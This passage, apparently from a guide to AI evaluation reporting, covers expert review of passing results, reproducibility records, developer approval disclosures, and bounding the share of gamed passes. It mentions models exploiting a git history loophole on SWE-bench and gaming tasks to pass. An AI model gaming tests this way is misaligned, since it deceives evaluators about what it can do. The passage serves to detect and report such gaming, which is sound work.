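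A reader who doubts the 75% hit rate can redo the calculation with a lower one. If experts in the field often disagree, a second specialist should review some of the same passes, and the report should include how often the two agreed.

Others also need enough detail to repeat the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings, and keep the logs of both the model and any AI judge. It also recommends testing AI judges against human labels on a representative sample. CAISI recommends publishing transcripts. Outsiders used published transcripts to measure the effect of the git history loophole on SWE-bench's leaderboard. If the tasks must stay secret, an evaluator can release a representative subset,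 or at least describe the set-up and the review.

Readers should also know who could have changed the report. METR discloses that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Sometimes no available expert can judge part of the results. Suppose 60 of the 300 passes are in a field where the evaluator has no specialist, and the review of the other 240 suggests that 176 are clean. Applying the same rate of gaming to the 60 would be a guess, and they may well be the hardest tasks. The evaluator can instead report a range, from 35% if all 60 were gamed to 47% if none were, before allowing for sampling error.
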